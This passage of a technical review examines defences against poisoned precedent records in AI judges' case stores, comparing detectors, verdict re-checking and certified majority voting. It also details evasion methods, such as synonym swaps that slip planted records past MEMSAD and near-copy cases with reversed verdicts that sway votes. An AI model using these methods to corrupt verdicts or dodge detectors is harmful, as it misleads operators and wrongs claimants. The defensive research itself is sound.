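For cases that can't wait even that long, Karunanidhi suggests limiting how many of the retrieved records can be untrusted, instead of lowering untrusted records' scores. Nobody has tested this yet. In a simple vote, if CaseLaw allowed one unvetted case among its 16, that case could reduce the winning verdict's lead by at most two votes, so it couldn't overturn a result of six votes to three. The limit would be useless in a system that retrieves a single precedent, such as the image guardrail, because the unvetted case would be the only one the judge saw.

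Moderators most want to rush cases that block a new kind of harm. In Membrane, false records of this type tripled false refusals, while false permissive records had almost no effect. A fast route for blocking cases therefore needs its own safeguard, such as automatic expiry after a day unless a second person approves the case.

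## Detecting and removing poisoned cases

The faster cases can enter the store, the more an operator needs software to detect suspicious ones. This detector can run when a case enters the store, when a search returns it, or after someone notices a wrong verdict. Researchers have tested detectors at all three points, but on question answering and agent memory, not on an AI judge's case store. A detector's false positive rate is the share of genuine records it flags, and its miss rate is the share of poisoned records it lets through.

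### When a case enters the store

Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, screens new records for an agent's memory. It relies on the fact that a planted record has to resemble the requests it targets. If H is a list of recent requests and E(c) is the embedding of a new record c, the record's anomaly score is its similarity to the closest request:

s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), over all requests q in H

The detector also computes this score for a sample of trusted records, which gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. It rejects the new record if

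s(c) > μ + κσ

where κ sets the strictness and was 2 in the main tests. The version Gowda tested averages s(c) with the record's mean similarity to all recent requests, in order to catch records aimed at many of them.

Gowda proves that an attacker who lowers s(c) by gradually moving the record's embedding also lowers the record's rank in the search. Another proof guarantees detection if the planted record is closer to the targeted request than any trusted record is, by a margin of at least κσ plus an allowance for error in the threshold. That guarantee assumes the targeted request is in H and fairly typical of it. An accomplice can break this assumption by filling the history with odd requests.

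The error rates were less impressive than the proofs. In a memory of 1,000 synthetic records, MEMSAD flagged no genuine ones, with a 95% interval that reaches 0.4%. It caught 40% of the records planted by MINJA, although it caught 80% or more in other set-ups in the paper. It caught none of AgentPoison's records at first. It caught all of them after Gowda calibrated it for requests containing the attacker's phrase, but a defender would not normally know that phrase.

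Replacing four or five words per record with synonyms got 80% to 100% of planted records past detection without hurting their retrieval. The proof about gradual changes doesn't cover whole-word swaps. But the swaps changed the similarity by only 0.01 to 0.02, so they can only have helped records that were already close to the threshold.

MEMSAD would face a more basic problem in a case store, because past submissions naturally resemble new ones. Gowda's trusted records were things like reminders and calendar events. If genuine cases have a mean score of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.06, the threshold is 1.02, which no record can exceed because the maximum cosine similarity is 1. With a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold is 0.90, and the detector would reject the closest genuine precedents along with the planted near-copies.

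Gowda also tested watermarking. The operator phrases legitimate records so that certain words appear slightly more often than they would by chance, and the system rejects any record without that pattern. In simulation, this caught every planted record with no false positives, but it fails without warning when an agent saves records by a route that skips the marking step.

In a case store, a watermark would help against someone who writes new text directly into the database. It would not reveal a changed verdict, because the words that carry the pattern stay the same. A false case that fools an approver would also receive the watermark. Watermarking the facts also requires rewording what a claimant wrote, so a signature that covers every field seems a better fit.

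### When a search returns the case

Two unrelated defences for question answering share the name RAGuard. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes the older one. The system fetches 15 texts instead of the usual five, discards the suspicious ones and passes the best five that remain to the model. It splits each text into two parts and flags the text if their perplexities differ unusually, if either part has an unusually high perplexity, or if the whole text is unusually similar to the question. Comparing the parts makes sense against PoisonedRAG, an attack that joins a copy of the question to a false passage.

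Cheng and colleagues also had GPT-4 and human writers rephrase the poisoned texts to make them look ordinary. Each cell gives the miss rate, then the false positive rate.

| Detector and poisoned texts | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the whole text, PoisonedRAG | 40.7%, 69.7% | 41.6%, 39.6% | 58.7%, 70.4% |
| RAGuard, PoisonedRAG | 3.8%, 2.8% | 7.6%, 3.9% | 5.9%, 9.9% |
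| RAGuard, rephrased by GPT-4 | 4.8%, 9.7% | 6.7%, 3.9% | 6.2%, 10.0% |
| RAGuard, rephrased by people | 1.7%, 5.3% | 0.8%, 6.8% | 2.3%, 9.4% |

Rephrasing the poisoned texts hardly helped the attacker, and RAGuard missed fewer of the texts people had rewritten than of the originals. But the description of the similarity filter can't be complete. It sets the threshold at the top 2.5% of similarity scores in a random sample of 1,000 texts. If those scores measure similarity to the question, nearly all of the 15 texts that a search picks from millions would exceed the threshold, yet the measured false positive rates are low. An operator who copied the filter as written might discard almost everything the search returned.

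Perplexity is a poor signal of poisoning in a case store. In the refund experiments by Yao and colleagues, the false records were as fluent as the honest ones, since only the verdict differed. Even attacks that use stranger text often get past a perplexity filter. In *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested such a filter on an agent for hospital records that ran on GPT-5.4-mini. AgentPoison's success rate stayed at 100%, and MINJA's fell only from 91% to 70%.

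Filters for malicious content can also miss plausible false entries. *memorywire* (2026) tested OWASP's Agent Memory Guard, which looks for injected commands and leaked secrets, on plausible false memories. It scored 0.036 for recovery from the attack, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0. A fact-checker would do no better against a case with true facts and a wrong verdict.

Density checks look for groups of suspiciously similar texts, but genuine precedents form groups too, especially for common spam or claims made on a standard form. False positives are already common in question answering. In Cheng and colleagues' tests without an attack, TrustRAG, which clusters the retrieved texts, flagged 21% to 47% of harmless texts.

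The newer RAGuard measures a text's influence on the answer. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, have the model answer once with all five retrieved texts and once with each text left out. Each text i then gets the score

Aᵢ = (1 − sᵢ) + 0.5 × max(0, ΔHᵢ)

where sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the answers with and without the text, and ΔHᵢ is how much the model's uncertainty falls when the text is gone. The system removes the text with the highest score and answers again.

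The attack success rate was zero in every run with this filter, but even without a defence the attacks succeeded on only 3% to 10% of questions. The poisoned passages were fluent rewrites of genuine ones. Kumar and colleagues have not yet tried the filter on PoisonedRAG, and they report neither a miss rate nor a false positive rate for it. A drop in retrieval accuracy suggests that the filter does remove some genuine passages. With 30% of the data poisoned, it reduced the share of questions for which the search results included the right passage from 31.8% to 27.4%, a loss of about one in seven of those questions.

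An AI judge would be harder to protect this way. A judge that can only approve or deny gives the filter little to compare, although the operator could compare probabilities instead, such as Class-RAG's score for "unsafe". On close calls, the verdict can change between runs with the same cases, so a change after removing one case may be due to chance. Kumar and colleagues warn that when the model is guessing, the filter removes texts almost at random.

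The filter also misses false records that agree with each other. In the Steam example, removing one of the three false approvals would still leave the judge with two. In a CaseLaw vote of six to three, removing one vote would not change the outcome.

### After a wrong verdict

Once someone has noticed a wrong verdict, the operator knows which submission to investigate and can look for the responsible case. Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, do this for agent memory by repeating the harmful run without each retrieved record in turn. A record's influence is

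I(m) = h(y) − h(y₋ₘ)

where y is the original output, y₋ₘ is the output without record m, and h is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. The system also gives each record a contradiction score. For every similar record in memory, a language model estimates how strongly the two contradict each other, and the system multiplies this by their similarity and adds up the results. It then ranks the records by a weighted average, with 60% on influence and 40% on contradiction, and deletes the highest.

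Tan and colleagues tested this against MINJA on a question-answering agent with 20% of its memory poisoned and a shopping agent with 15% poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate before and after each method deleted the same number of records.

| Agent and model | Before | Random deletion | Influence only | Contradiction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70% | 74% | 32% | 46% | 0% |
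| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50% | 49% | 34% | 32% | 0% |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70% | 70% | 28% | 49% | 10% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83% | 87% | 48% | 47% | 0% |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80% | 82% | 46% | 45% | 0% |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80% | 78% | 46% | 50% | 0% |

The method stopped working when the poisoned share reached about a quarter. After the clean-up, attacks still succeeded 40% to 70% of the time on the question-answering agent and at least 80% of the time on the shopping agent. With that many false records, removing one leaves others that support the same output, and the false records no longer contradict most of their neighbours. An attacker is unlikely to control a quarter of a large case store, but could easily supply a quarter of the cases near one unusual submission, and both scores are based on those nearby cases.

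The tests also gave MemAudit a clearer signal of harm than most operators would have. A shopping agent's run counted as harmful if the agent bought the attacker's chosen product. The operator of an AI judge would mostly have to rely on complaints and appeals. People whose posts were wrongly removed may complain, but a claimant who got an undeserved refund won't, so the operator would have to check a sample of approved submissions to find wrongful approvals.

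*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system that starts from a wrong answer reported by a user. It retrieves the five texts nearest to the question and uses a language model to check whether each one pushes the reader towards that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It sets aside the texts that do and searches again until it has five that don't. Across three attacks and three datasets, the false positive rate was at most 2.7% and the miss rate at most 3.2%.

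RAGForensics works because genuine texts rarely support a particular wrong answer. In a case store, however, every genuine approval supports a verdict of "approve". If that verdict was wrong, RAGForensics could keep flagging genuine approvals until it had found enough cases that didn't favour approval. An operator who deleted everything it flagged would remove the approvals from that part of the store.

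RAGForensics tests whether poisoning caused an error by removing the suspect texts and running the question again. If the answer is still wrong in the same way, the system attributes the error to the model. This test would be worth running several times on an AI judge before anyone accuses a colleague of tampering.

DREAM, the repair method that Liu, Liang and colleagues propose, adds random noise to every embedding in memory and scores how well each record withstands it, instead of tracing an output to a record. Records that score unusually low gradually lose weight in the search, while useful ones regain it. On the hospital agent with GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut AgentPoison's success rate from 100% to 2% and MINJA's from 91% to 2%. Accuracy on ordinary requests also rose, from 71% to 85% in the AgentPoison test.

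DREAM would probably not work on a case store. If all embeddings have length 1, the same amount of noise turns each one by about the same angle, regardless of the text. Two of the three parts of DREAM's score depend only on that angle, so they would be about the same for every case. The third part gives lower scores to records near the average of the whole memory, which in a case store would be the most typical cases. If the embedding is computed from the facts alone, changing the recorded verdict doesn't change the score. The same is true of any detector that uses only embeddings, including MEMSAD.

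### Similar facts with opposite verdicts

A better check for a case store would compare each verdict with those of the most similar cases. The idea is old. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps* traces it to Wilson, who in 1972 proposed flagging an item when most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), which audits training data where an attacker has changed only the labels, also uses a graded version:

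margin = (mean similarity to neighbours with the leading rival label) − (mean similarity to neighbours with the same label)

A high margin means that the item looks more like cases with another verdict than like cases with its own.

The use closest to moderation is in *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), which looks for wrong labels among 870,514 apps that Google either removed from its store or kept. It repeats the check with 5, 10, 20 and 50 neighbours because the number of neighbours changes which apps get flagged.

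A check that compares each case's label with those of its nearest neighbours can miss cases planted in groups if it uses too few neighbours. Suppose an attacker plants six near-identical cases marked "approve" in an area of the store where every genuine case is marked "deny". With five neighbours, the check compares each planted case only with the other five and passes it. With 20, the neighbours are five approvals and 15 denials, so the check flags the case. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) applies this idea to classifier training data by comparing the most common label among the nearest neighbours with the most common label among twice as many.

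The harder problem is that honest cases with similar facts often have opposite verdicts. Suppose a store holds the six near-copies of one request from the refund experiments, three correctly approved and three correctly denied, and each case's five nearest neighbours are the other five. Each case has two neighbours that agree and three that disagree, so a majority rule flags all six. If an attacker changes one approval to "deny", that case and the three honest denials each have three neighbours that agree and two that disagree, so all four pass. The check then flags only the two remaining honest approvals.

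The available measurements are mixed. Tan and colleagues tested both the contradiction score in the table and a simple filter that deleted the records that most contradicted their nearest neighbours. The contradiction score alone reduced attack success to 32% to 50%, but the filter left it at 58% to 79%, not much better than random deletion. The two checks sound almost the same, so the details seem to matter a great deal. Both looked for contradictions between passages of text, which are harder to compare than recorded verdicts.

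A neighbour check is therefore more useful for choosing what a person should read than for deciding what to delete. It could show a reviewer two similar cases with opposite verdicts, and the reviewer could look for the fact that explains the difference under the rules, such as playtime in the Steam example. If no relevant fact differs, at least one verdict is probably wrong, or the policy changed between them.

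### Why most alerts would be false

Suppose a store of 40,000 cases contains 40 poisoned ones, and a detector has a miss rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 4%, roughly in line with the published results for question answering. It catches 36 of the poisoned cases. It also flags 4% of the 39,960 genuine ones, or about 1,600. The share of alerts that are right is

36 / (36 + 1,598) ≈ 2.2%

Deleting every flagged case would remove about 44 genuine cases for each poisoned one. Checking them all would take one person about 136 hours at five minutes per case, or more than three working weeks. A reviewer who sees dozens of genuine cases in a row may also start approving them by habit and miss the few poisoned ones.

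The false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% for half of the alerts to be right. MEMSAD's result of no false positives doesn't show that its rate is that low, because the upper end of its interval, 0.4%, would still mean about 160 false alarms in this store. If a second check had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's, about 32 poisoned cases and 64 genuine ones would remain flagged after both checks. The mistakes would probably be related, though, since most detectors are prone to flagging honest exceptions to a rule.

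The review workload depends on when the detector runs. If 100 new cases arrive each day, a 4% false positive rate at entry produces about four false alarms a day, which a small team can handle. Running the same detector on the 16 cases that CaseLaw retrieves for each post would raise at least one false alarm on about 48% of posts, assuming its errors are independent, and few operators could have people review that many.

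Reviewers could begin with the flagged cases that the search returns most often, since a case that is never retrieved does no harm. That order would find a poisoned case early if it affects many verdicts, but it would put a case planted for a single claim near the bottom, so cases that swung a close vote or an expensive claim deserve early attention too.

### Reopening past verdicts

Even when a detector finds the right case, deleting it can remove something worth keeping. *MemSecBench* (2026) tested agents with poisoned memories. The agents passed the check for removing the false content in 86.3% of cases, but the check for preserving harmless memories in only 62.5%. In the tests for memorywire, every automatic method that left the rest of memory intact failed when the attacker had embedded the false content in a genuine record, and such records had to go to a person.

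Because a case store keeps the verdict in a separate field, a reviewer can correct a wrong verdict and keep the case if the facts are genuine. If someone altered the facts, the reviewer needs the original version from the change log or an old snapshot.

Neither correction changes the verdicts that the poisoned case has already influenced. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared deleting records with repairing their effects in agents that handled shopping, travel and customer support. The researchers identified the faulty records in advance for every method. Deleting all the retrieved memories produced a correct final answer in 34% of 150 tasks, and wiping the whole memory did so in 41%. The researchers' own method follows logged links from the faulty record to the claims, actions and answers that depended on it, then redoes the affected steps.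 It succeeded in 85% of tasks.

About 27% of the repaired tasks failed again when the agent repeated the last request with the repaired memory. Most of these failures involved outdated records, not poisoned ones. Redoing nearly every step cut the rate to 7% but took 24 model calls per task instead of about six.

Two features of the method don't suit a judge. It corrects only the final answer of a session, but an operator needs to correct earlier verdicts. It also keeps a conclusion if even one unaffected source supports it. A refund based on one honest approval and two false ones would therefore stand, even though the judge might have refused it without the false ones.

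A more suitable procedure for a case store would look like this:

1. List every verdict for which the search returned the poisoned case. If there are no retrieval logs, repeat the searches on a copy of the store from that time.
2. Decide those submissions again with the corrected store. A system that counts votes can recount exactly. A model should decide each one several times, because a close call can change by chance.
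3. If a verdict changes and the system had saved it as a stored case, correct that case too, then return to the first step for the verdicts it influenced.
4. Have a person confirm each changed verdict and choose a remedy.

Suppose a poisoned case P helped a claimant win claim 1, the judge saved that approval as case Q, and Q later helped with claim 2. If claim 1 still deserves approval without P, Q is sound and claim 2 can stand. If not, both Q and claim 2 need correcting. Rechecking verdicts in date order avoids testing an early verdict against later ones that may depend on it. Model-written guidelines, like those in CyberJurors, need the same treatment if they were based on P.

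Vote counts make the list much shorter. One poisoned case can shift the lead by at most two votes, so only CaseLaw verdicts won by one or two votes could change. If three of the 16 cases are poisoned, verdicts won by up to six votes could change.

Operators can't identify every affected verdict from retrieval logs. If the attacker deleted a case, or changed its embedding so that searches no longer returned it, the log won't list it for the submissions it should have influenced. The operator has to restore the case and repeat old searches to see where it would have appeared.

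Changing the store cannot recover a refund the operator has already paid or make up for the months a post was missing. The operator also has to decide whether to reclaim money from someone who unknowingly benefited from a poisoned case. People whose submissions were wrongly blocked may have given up long ago, so the operator would have to contact them instead of waiting for an appeal.

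## Limiting what a poisoned case can do once retrieved

Repairing past verdicts is slow and can't undo all the harm, so operators also need to limit how far a poisoned case can move a verdict once it is retrieved. They can change what the judge sees of each case, or how the cases combine into a verdict. The only direct test on a judge is a re-checking experiment by Yao and colleagues. Most of the other evidence comes from question answering.

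### Deciding each retrieved case again

The store in this experiment held 468 cases under six fictional policies. DeepSeek had confirmed 288 of the verdicts by deciding each case the same way twice, and code had worked out the other 180 from a single rule. Yao and colleagues then reversed up to half of the verdicts, either at random or starting with the cases that a keyword search ranked highest. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided 34 close-call requests three times each, reading the three cases that the search returned.

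To protect the judge, a second model, the verifier, decided each retrieved case again from the rules and the case's facts, without seeing the recorded verdict. The judge then saw the verifier's decision instead of that verdict. Two versions of the check made a separate call for every case, with either DeepSeek or Claude Haiku 5.5 as the verifier. Two cheaper versions decided all three retrieved cases in one call, then made separate calls only for cases that the verifier was unsure of or that matched the request especially closely.

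The team decided in advance that, with 25% of the verdicts reversed at random, the check should cut the resulting shift in decisions by at least 70%. The check missed this goal. Its four versions cut the shift by an estimated 31% to 50%, and all four intervals included zero. The check did much better on a second measure, which the team hadn't planned.

### Why the two measures disagree

Both measures compare the judge's decision with the one it made when every stored verdict was correct. Write y for the new decision and y₀ for the old one, with 1 for approval and 0 for denial. Each decision then scores

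s × (y − y₀)

where s is +1 if a set of three verdicts contains more approvals than the correct set, −1 if it contains fewer, and 0 if the numbers are equal. The average score is the shift, in percentage points. The measures differ in which three verdicts determine s.

The planned measure uses the verdicts the judge reads. Suppose all three retrieved cases should be denied and an attacker has changed one to "approve". Without a verifier, the judge reads one approval too many, so s is +1 and a switch from denial to approval scores +1. If a verifier decides all three cases correctly, s is 0 and the request scores zero whatever the judge decides. But if the verifier wrongly approves a case the attacker never touched, s is +1 again, and a switch to approval counts as if the attacker had caused it.

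The second measure always takes s from the attacker's reversals, so the verifier's mistakes no longer set the direction. The table reports this measure for a store with 25% of its verdicts reversed. The last column gives accuracy on 44 other requests with clear answers when the reversals are random.

| What the judge works from | Shift, random reversals | Shift, targeted reversals | Accuracy on clear requests |
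|---|---|---|---|
| Stored verdicts | +18.3 | +40.2 | 94.7% |
| Stored verdicts, with an instruction to work out each past decision again | +10.8 | +39.2 | 97.0% |
| Stored verdicts, majority of four decisions | +17.6 | +43.1 | 97.7% |
| DeepSeek verifier, separate calls | −2.0 | +4.9 | 97.0% |
| Haiku verifier, separate calls | +3.9 | +9.8 | 96.2% |
| DeepSeek verifier, joint call first | +5.9 | +8.8 | 94.7% |
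| Haiku verifier, joint call first | −1.0 | +9.8 | 97.0% |
| Facts only, verdicts hidden | +2.9 | +16.7 | 96.2% |
| No past cases | +7.8 | +18.6 | 89.4% |

The verifiers reduced the shift by 12 to 20 points under random reversals and by 30 to 35 points under targeted ones, compared with using the stored verdicts. The interval excluded zero for three of the four versions under random reversals and for all four under targeted ones.

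A positive number in this table doesn't always mean the attack did damage. A judge that sees no past cases can't respond to a reversed verdict, yet its decisions shift by 7.8 and 18.6 points. The shifts are measured against a judge that reads correct verdicts, which pull its decisions towards them. Removing that pull moves decisions in the same direction as false verdicts would. The verifiers don't read the stored verdicts either, so reversing them can't affect the result. The verifiers' small shifts mean that their own verdicts were a good substitute for the correct ones.

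The second measure therefore comes closer to what an operator under attack wants to know, though an unplanned analysis of 34 requests is weaker evidence than a planned one. The first measure shows that the check has a downside when nobody is attacking. In an unaltered store, decisions made with a verifier differed from decisions made with the stored verdicts 22% to 30% of the time, while repeating a decision with the stored verdicts changed it 14.7% of the time. The increase over that 14.7% was statistically clear for only one of the four versions.

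Asking the judge to do the checking itself barely helped against targeted reversals. Taking the majority of four decisions barely helped either, because all four were based on the same false verdicts. Targeted reversals of 10% of the store shifted unprotected decisions by 53.3 points, but reversing 25% shifted them by only 40.2 points, because false approvals and false denials more often cancelled out among the three retrieved cases at the higher rate.

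DeepSeek may have had an advantage as a verifier because it had originally confirmed most of the correct verdicts, although Haiku did about as well. The check also depends on accurate facts, so the verifier will probably accept a false verdict if an attacker rewrites the case's facts to fit it.

An operator could reduce the computation by running the check once per stored case, since the verifier's input does not include the new submission. That would take 468 calls for this store instead of up to three or four for every request. The operator would have to repeat the check after each policy change and protect the saved results as carefully as the verdicts they replace.

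### Hiding the recorded verdicts

An attacker who changes only the recorded verdicts achieves nothing if the judge never sees them. Hiding the verdicts needs no extra model calls, and in Yao and colleagues' experiment it did about as well as the verifiers under random reversals. Under targeted reversals the shift was larger, at 16.7 points, so the judge lost more of the influence of correct verdicts than with a verifier. On requests with clear answers, seeing only the facts of past cases still seemed to help: accuracy was 96.2%, compared with 89.4% without past cases.

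A past case's facts can still bias the judge when its verdict is hidden. In the refund experiments, strong past cases lowered approval even without verdicts. An operator who hides the verdicts would also have to hide the rationales, because a rationale usually reveals the verdict.

In some systems, hiding the verdicts also removes the main reason for keeping precedents. In the Class-RAG example about surgeons, the verdicts carried information that the prompts alone did not. Hiding them therefore suits a refund desk with detailed written rules better than a moderation team whose standard exists mostly in its past decisions. It can't work in CaseLaw, because CaseLaw uses the recorded verdicts as votes.

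### Reading the cases one at a time

Another approach lets the judge see the verdicts but stops one case from affecting how it reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced this idea for question answering with a system called RobustRAG. It splits the retrieved passages into groups, usually of one passage each, and has the model answer from each group alone. It then combines the answers in a way that limits each one's influence.

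Free-text answers are hard to combine because the same answer can be worded differently, as with "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest". One version of RobustRAG counts the keywords in the separate answers and has the model write a final answer from the common ones, without the passages. Another adds up the model's next-word probabilities across the groups. A majority vote is enough for multiple-choice questions, and also for an AI judge with a few fixed verdicts. The judge could decide the submission ten times, each time with a different stored case, and adopt the most common verdict.

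A false claim in a case's rationale that older decisions no longer apply could then affect only one of the ten verdicts, instead of discrediting every genuine case retrieved with it.

### When a majority cannot change

Suppose the winning verdict leads the runner-up by d votes. As in CaseLaw's vote, each corrupted case cuts that lead by at most two. After c corrupted cases the lead is still at least d − 2c, and the verdict can't change if

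d > 2c

In a majority vote over ten cases with two possible verdicts, one corrupted case can turn a six-to-four result into a tie. A seven-to-three result can withstand one corrupted case, an eight-to-two result can withstand two, and a unanimous result can withstand four.

Xiang and colleagues state the condition differently because their main attacker inserts passages. The c planted passages push out c genuine ones. If the winner leads by more than c votes among the remaining genuine passages, the c planted votes can't change the result. The two conditions are consistent because losing c genuine votes cuts the original lead by at most c, so an original lead above 2c always leaves one above c.

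The tie rule can make a small difference. Jia and colleagues break ties by a fixed order of verdicts, so a lead of exactly 2c is also safe when the winner comes first in that order. A claims team could put first the verdict that would be less costly if wrong. CaseLaw breaks ties by similarity, which gives no such protection because it favours planted near-copies.

An operator sees the votes only after any tampering, but the inequality also applies to those votes. If the attacker changed at most c records and the observed lead is more than 2c, the untampered store would have given the same verdict. The operator has to choose c, because no vote count can show how many of the cases are false.

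The proof also assumes that the model gives the same answer whenever it reads the same case. Xiang and colleagues ensure this by always taking the model's most likely next word. Yao and colleagues used random sampling, which could change a close decision between runs even without an attack.

### What the guarantee costs

In Xiang and colleagues' tests with ten passages, Llama 2 answered 79% of multiple-choice questions correctly when it read the passages together and 78% when it read them separately. For 69% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in one planted passage. With short free-text answers to questions from the same source, Mistral 7B got 71% right without an attack, but the proof covered only 38%.

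Larger groups can raise accuracy because the model reads more each time, but they leave fewer votes to outnumber a false one. Retrieving more passages improved both accuracy and robustness, although the gains shrank after about ten. *Learning and Certification under Instance-targeted Poisoning* found that using more neighbours in a simple nearest-neighbour vote on images of handwritten digits made the vote harder to overturn but slightly less accurate. For an unusual claim, the tenth most similar case may have little relevance to the submission.

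Reading texts separately also stops the model from combining evidence. This may be why RobustRAG did poorly on HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. In tests reported in *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026), the PoisonedRAG attack still succeeded against RobustRAG on 23% to 34% of HotpotQA questions when one text in ten was poisoned. A judge that reads one case at a time similarly can't compare an approved case with a denied one to find the fact that separates them.

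A newer attack, described in *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026), did better still. Against a defence modelled on RobustRAG, a single planted document succeeded on 43% of questions from Natural Questions, 39% from HotpotQA and 20% from MS-MARCO. One vote in ten shouldn't win that often. It probably did because many genuine passages don't contain the answer, so the model produces no answer from them and they add no votes. The same could happen to an AI judge. If only three of ten retrieved cases are relevant to the submission, the attacker has to beat only three votes.

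The guarantee no longer holds once half the retrieved cases are corrupted, and it never shows that the original verdict was right. It also often fails in close cases, where precedents matter most, because the vote is often narrow.

### Newer ways to find an honest majority

Several later systems for question answering try to keep the protection of a majority while losing less information. The figures below are for Natural Questions, but the studies used different attacks and settings, so the rows are not directly comparable.

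| System and model | Accuracy without attack, undefended → defended | Accuracy under attack, undefended → defended | What the guarantee requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, Llama 2 | 57% → 56% | 33% → 55% | common keywords that the planted passages can't outweigh |
| ReliabilityRAG, GPT-4o-mini | 67% → 66% | 31% → 60% | at most a fifth of the texts corrupted, and few errors in detecting contradictions |
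| PRA-RAG, Mistral 7B | 61% → 60% | 26% → 62% | more than half of all small groups of texts free of poison |
| RAGSentinel, Mistral 7B | 71% → 69% | 53% → 63% | fewer than half of the texts poisoned, and a clear gap between their effect on an encoder and that of genuine texts |

*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also has the model answer from each text alone. Another model then marks which answers contradict each other, and the system keeps the largest set of texts whose answers don't conflict. If two sets are the same size, it prefers the one with the higher-ranked texts. The model then reads the chosen texts together, which recovers much of what is lost when it reads them separately. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini scored 80 out of 100 on a task of writing short biographies with this system, compared with 61 with RobustRAG and 81 with no defence.

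For a judge with two verdicts, this method becomes a majority vote, because every "approve" contradicts every "deny" and the largest consistent set is the larger side. The tie rule would then be a weakness. Shen and colleagues reason that attackers find it hard to reach the top of a web search, but a planted near-copy easily reaches the top of the results from a case store. An operator who adopted the method should rank cases by how trusted their source is instead of by similarity.

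*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) forms every possible small group of the retrieved texts and finds the tightest cluster that contains more than half of the groups. It then uses the group at the centre of that cluster as evidence. With eight texts in groups of three, one poisoned text leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but two leave only 20, which is less than half, so the guarantee covers only one poisoned text. The guarantee limits how far the combined embedding can move, but does not directly limit how much the answer can change. Like other checks that use only embeddings, the method would miss a reversed verdict in a store that embeds only the facts.

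PRA-RAG answered in about 6 seconds, compared with 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. The small loss of accuracy in the table is one of PRA-RAG's better results, but with Vicuna 7B, accuracy without an attack fell from 67% to 53%.

Quan and colleagues measure how each retrieved text changes the internal state of a separate open model, and discard texts whose effect is far from that of the majority. With one poisoned text among ten, attacks succeeded on 3% to 11% of questions. Attackers who knew the method but not that model's internal states did only slightly better. Once four or more of the ten texts were poisoned, the model gave the attacker's answer more often than the right one. With Llama 3.1 8B on MS-MARCO, the defense lowered accuracy from 86% to 72% when there was no attack.

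RAGSentinel's proof assumes that genuine texts agree with each other. This assumption is reasonable for a factual question with one answer, but genuine precedents on a close case may split five to three. A filter that treats the minority as outliers would remove correct decisions and make the verdict look more certain than it should.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) argues that a low attack success rate can also hide what a defence fails to protect. One of its tests uses planted passages that mislead the model only when combined with genuine evidence. Similarly, a false case might look harmless beside the submission but mislead the judge when read with honest cases.

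### Keeping false cases from filling the results

A vote protects the judge only while few of the retrieved cases are false, so simpler measures can help by reducing the number of false cases the judge reads. A relevance check removes cases unrelated to the submission. RobustRAG and ReliabilityRAG both drop passages that the model can't use to answer the question, and Membrane's critic does similar filtering for a guard. Shen and colleagues describe their filter as a convenience for noisy data, not as a defence. But a planted near-copy passes any such check because it is highly relevant.

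Sorting results by relevance did help when combined with separate reading. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) used both kinds of defence and cut the success rate of a question-answering attack from 57.5% to 25.6%, but answers took six times as long. The planted documents in that attack had to include extra wording to make it work, which a near-copy with a false verdict doesn't need.

Removing near-duplicates is more useful against an attacker who plants several versions of one case. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (2025) describes RAGDefender, which looks for clusters of very similar passages and removes them. RAGDefender beat RobustRAG in every setting the researchers compared, and it held up better than existing defences when attackers reworded their passages.

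An operator could give each cluster of near-identical cases one vote, so that six near-copies count no more than one case. Deleting whole clusters would also delete genuine precedents for common claims. If the newest case represents the cluster, an attacker can displace an honest precedent by planting a copy with the opposite verdict. Using the oldest vetted case avoids this, unless someone has altered that case. Nobody seems to have tested this approach on an AI judge.

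Class-RAG retrieves equal numbers of cases for each verdict. This can't work if the judge takes a simple majority of the recorded verdicts, because they would always tie. Nobody has measured how much protection the balance adds for a judge that reads the cases.

Instructing the judge to put the written rules above past cases may not be enough to limit a poisoned case's influence. The judge in the refund experiments had already been told to apply the written criteria, and the recorded verdicts still swayed it. A stricter instruction might do more.

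### Sending doubtful verdicts to a person

An operator could have the judge decide each submission twice, with and without past cases, and refer it to a person if the verdicts differ. This rule is untested, but the refund experiments show roughly what it would do on close calls. DeepSeek approved 55.1% of the public-policy requests without past cases and 5.6% when shown three false denials. The share of verdicts that changed must be at least the difference between those rates, so the rule would have referred at least 49.5% of the requests.

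| Three past cases shown | Approval rate | Minimum share referred |
|---|---|---|
| False denials | 5.6% | 49.5% |
| Honest denials | 28.7% | 26.4% |
| False approvals | 73.6% | 18.5% |
| Honest approvals | 44.1% | 11.0% |

The rule would also refer many requests where the past cases haven't been poisoned, because precedents are supposed to change some verdicts, and chance differences between runs would add more. Some of these referrals may still be useful, since a person may be the right one to settle a close call, but the workload could be heavy for a team that handles many discretionary claims.

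The rule can also miss an attack. Suppose the judge would wrongly approve a claim when deciding without precedents, but would reject it after seeing honest ones. If an attacker replaces the honest precedents with false approvals, the judge approves the claim both with and without precedents, and nobody reviews it.

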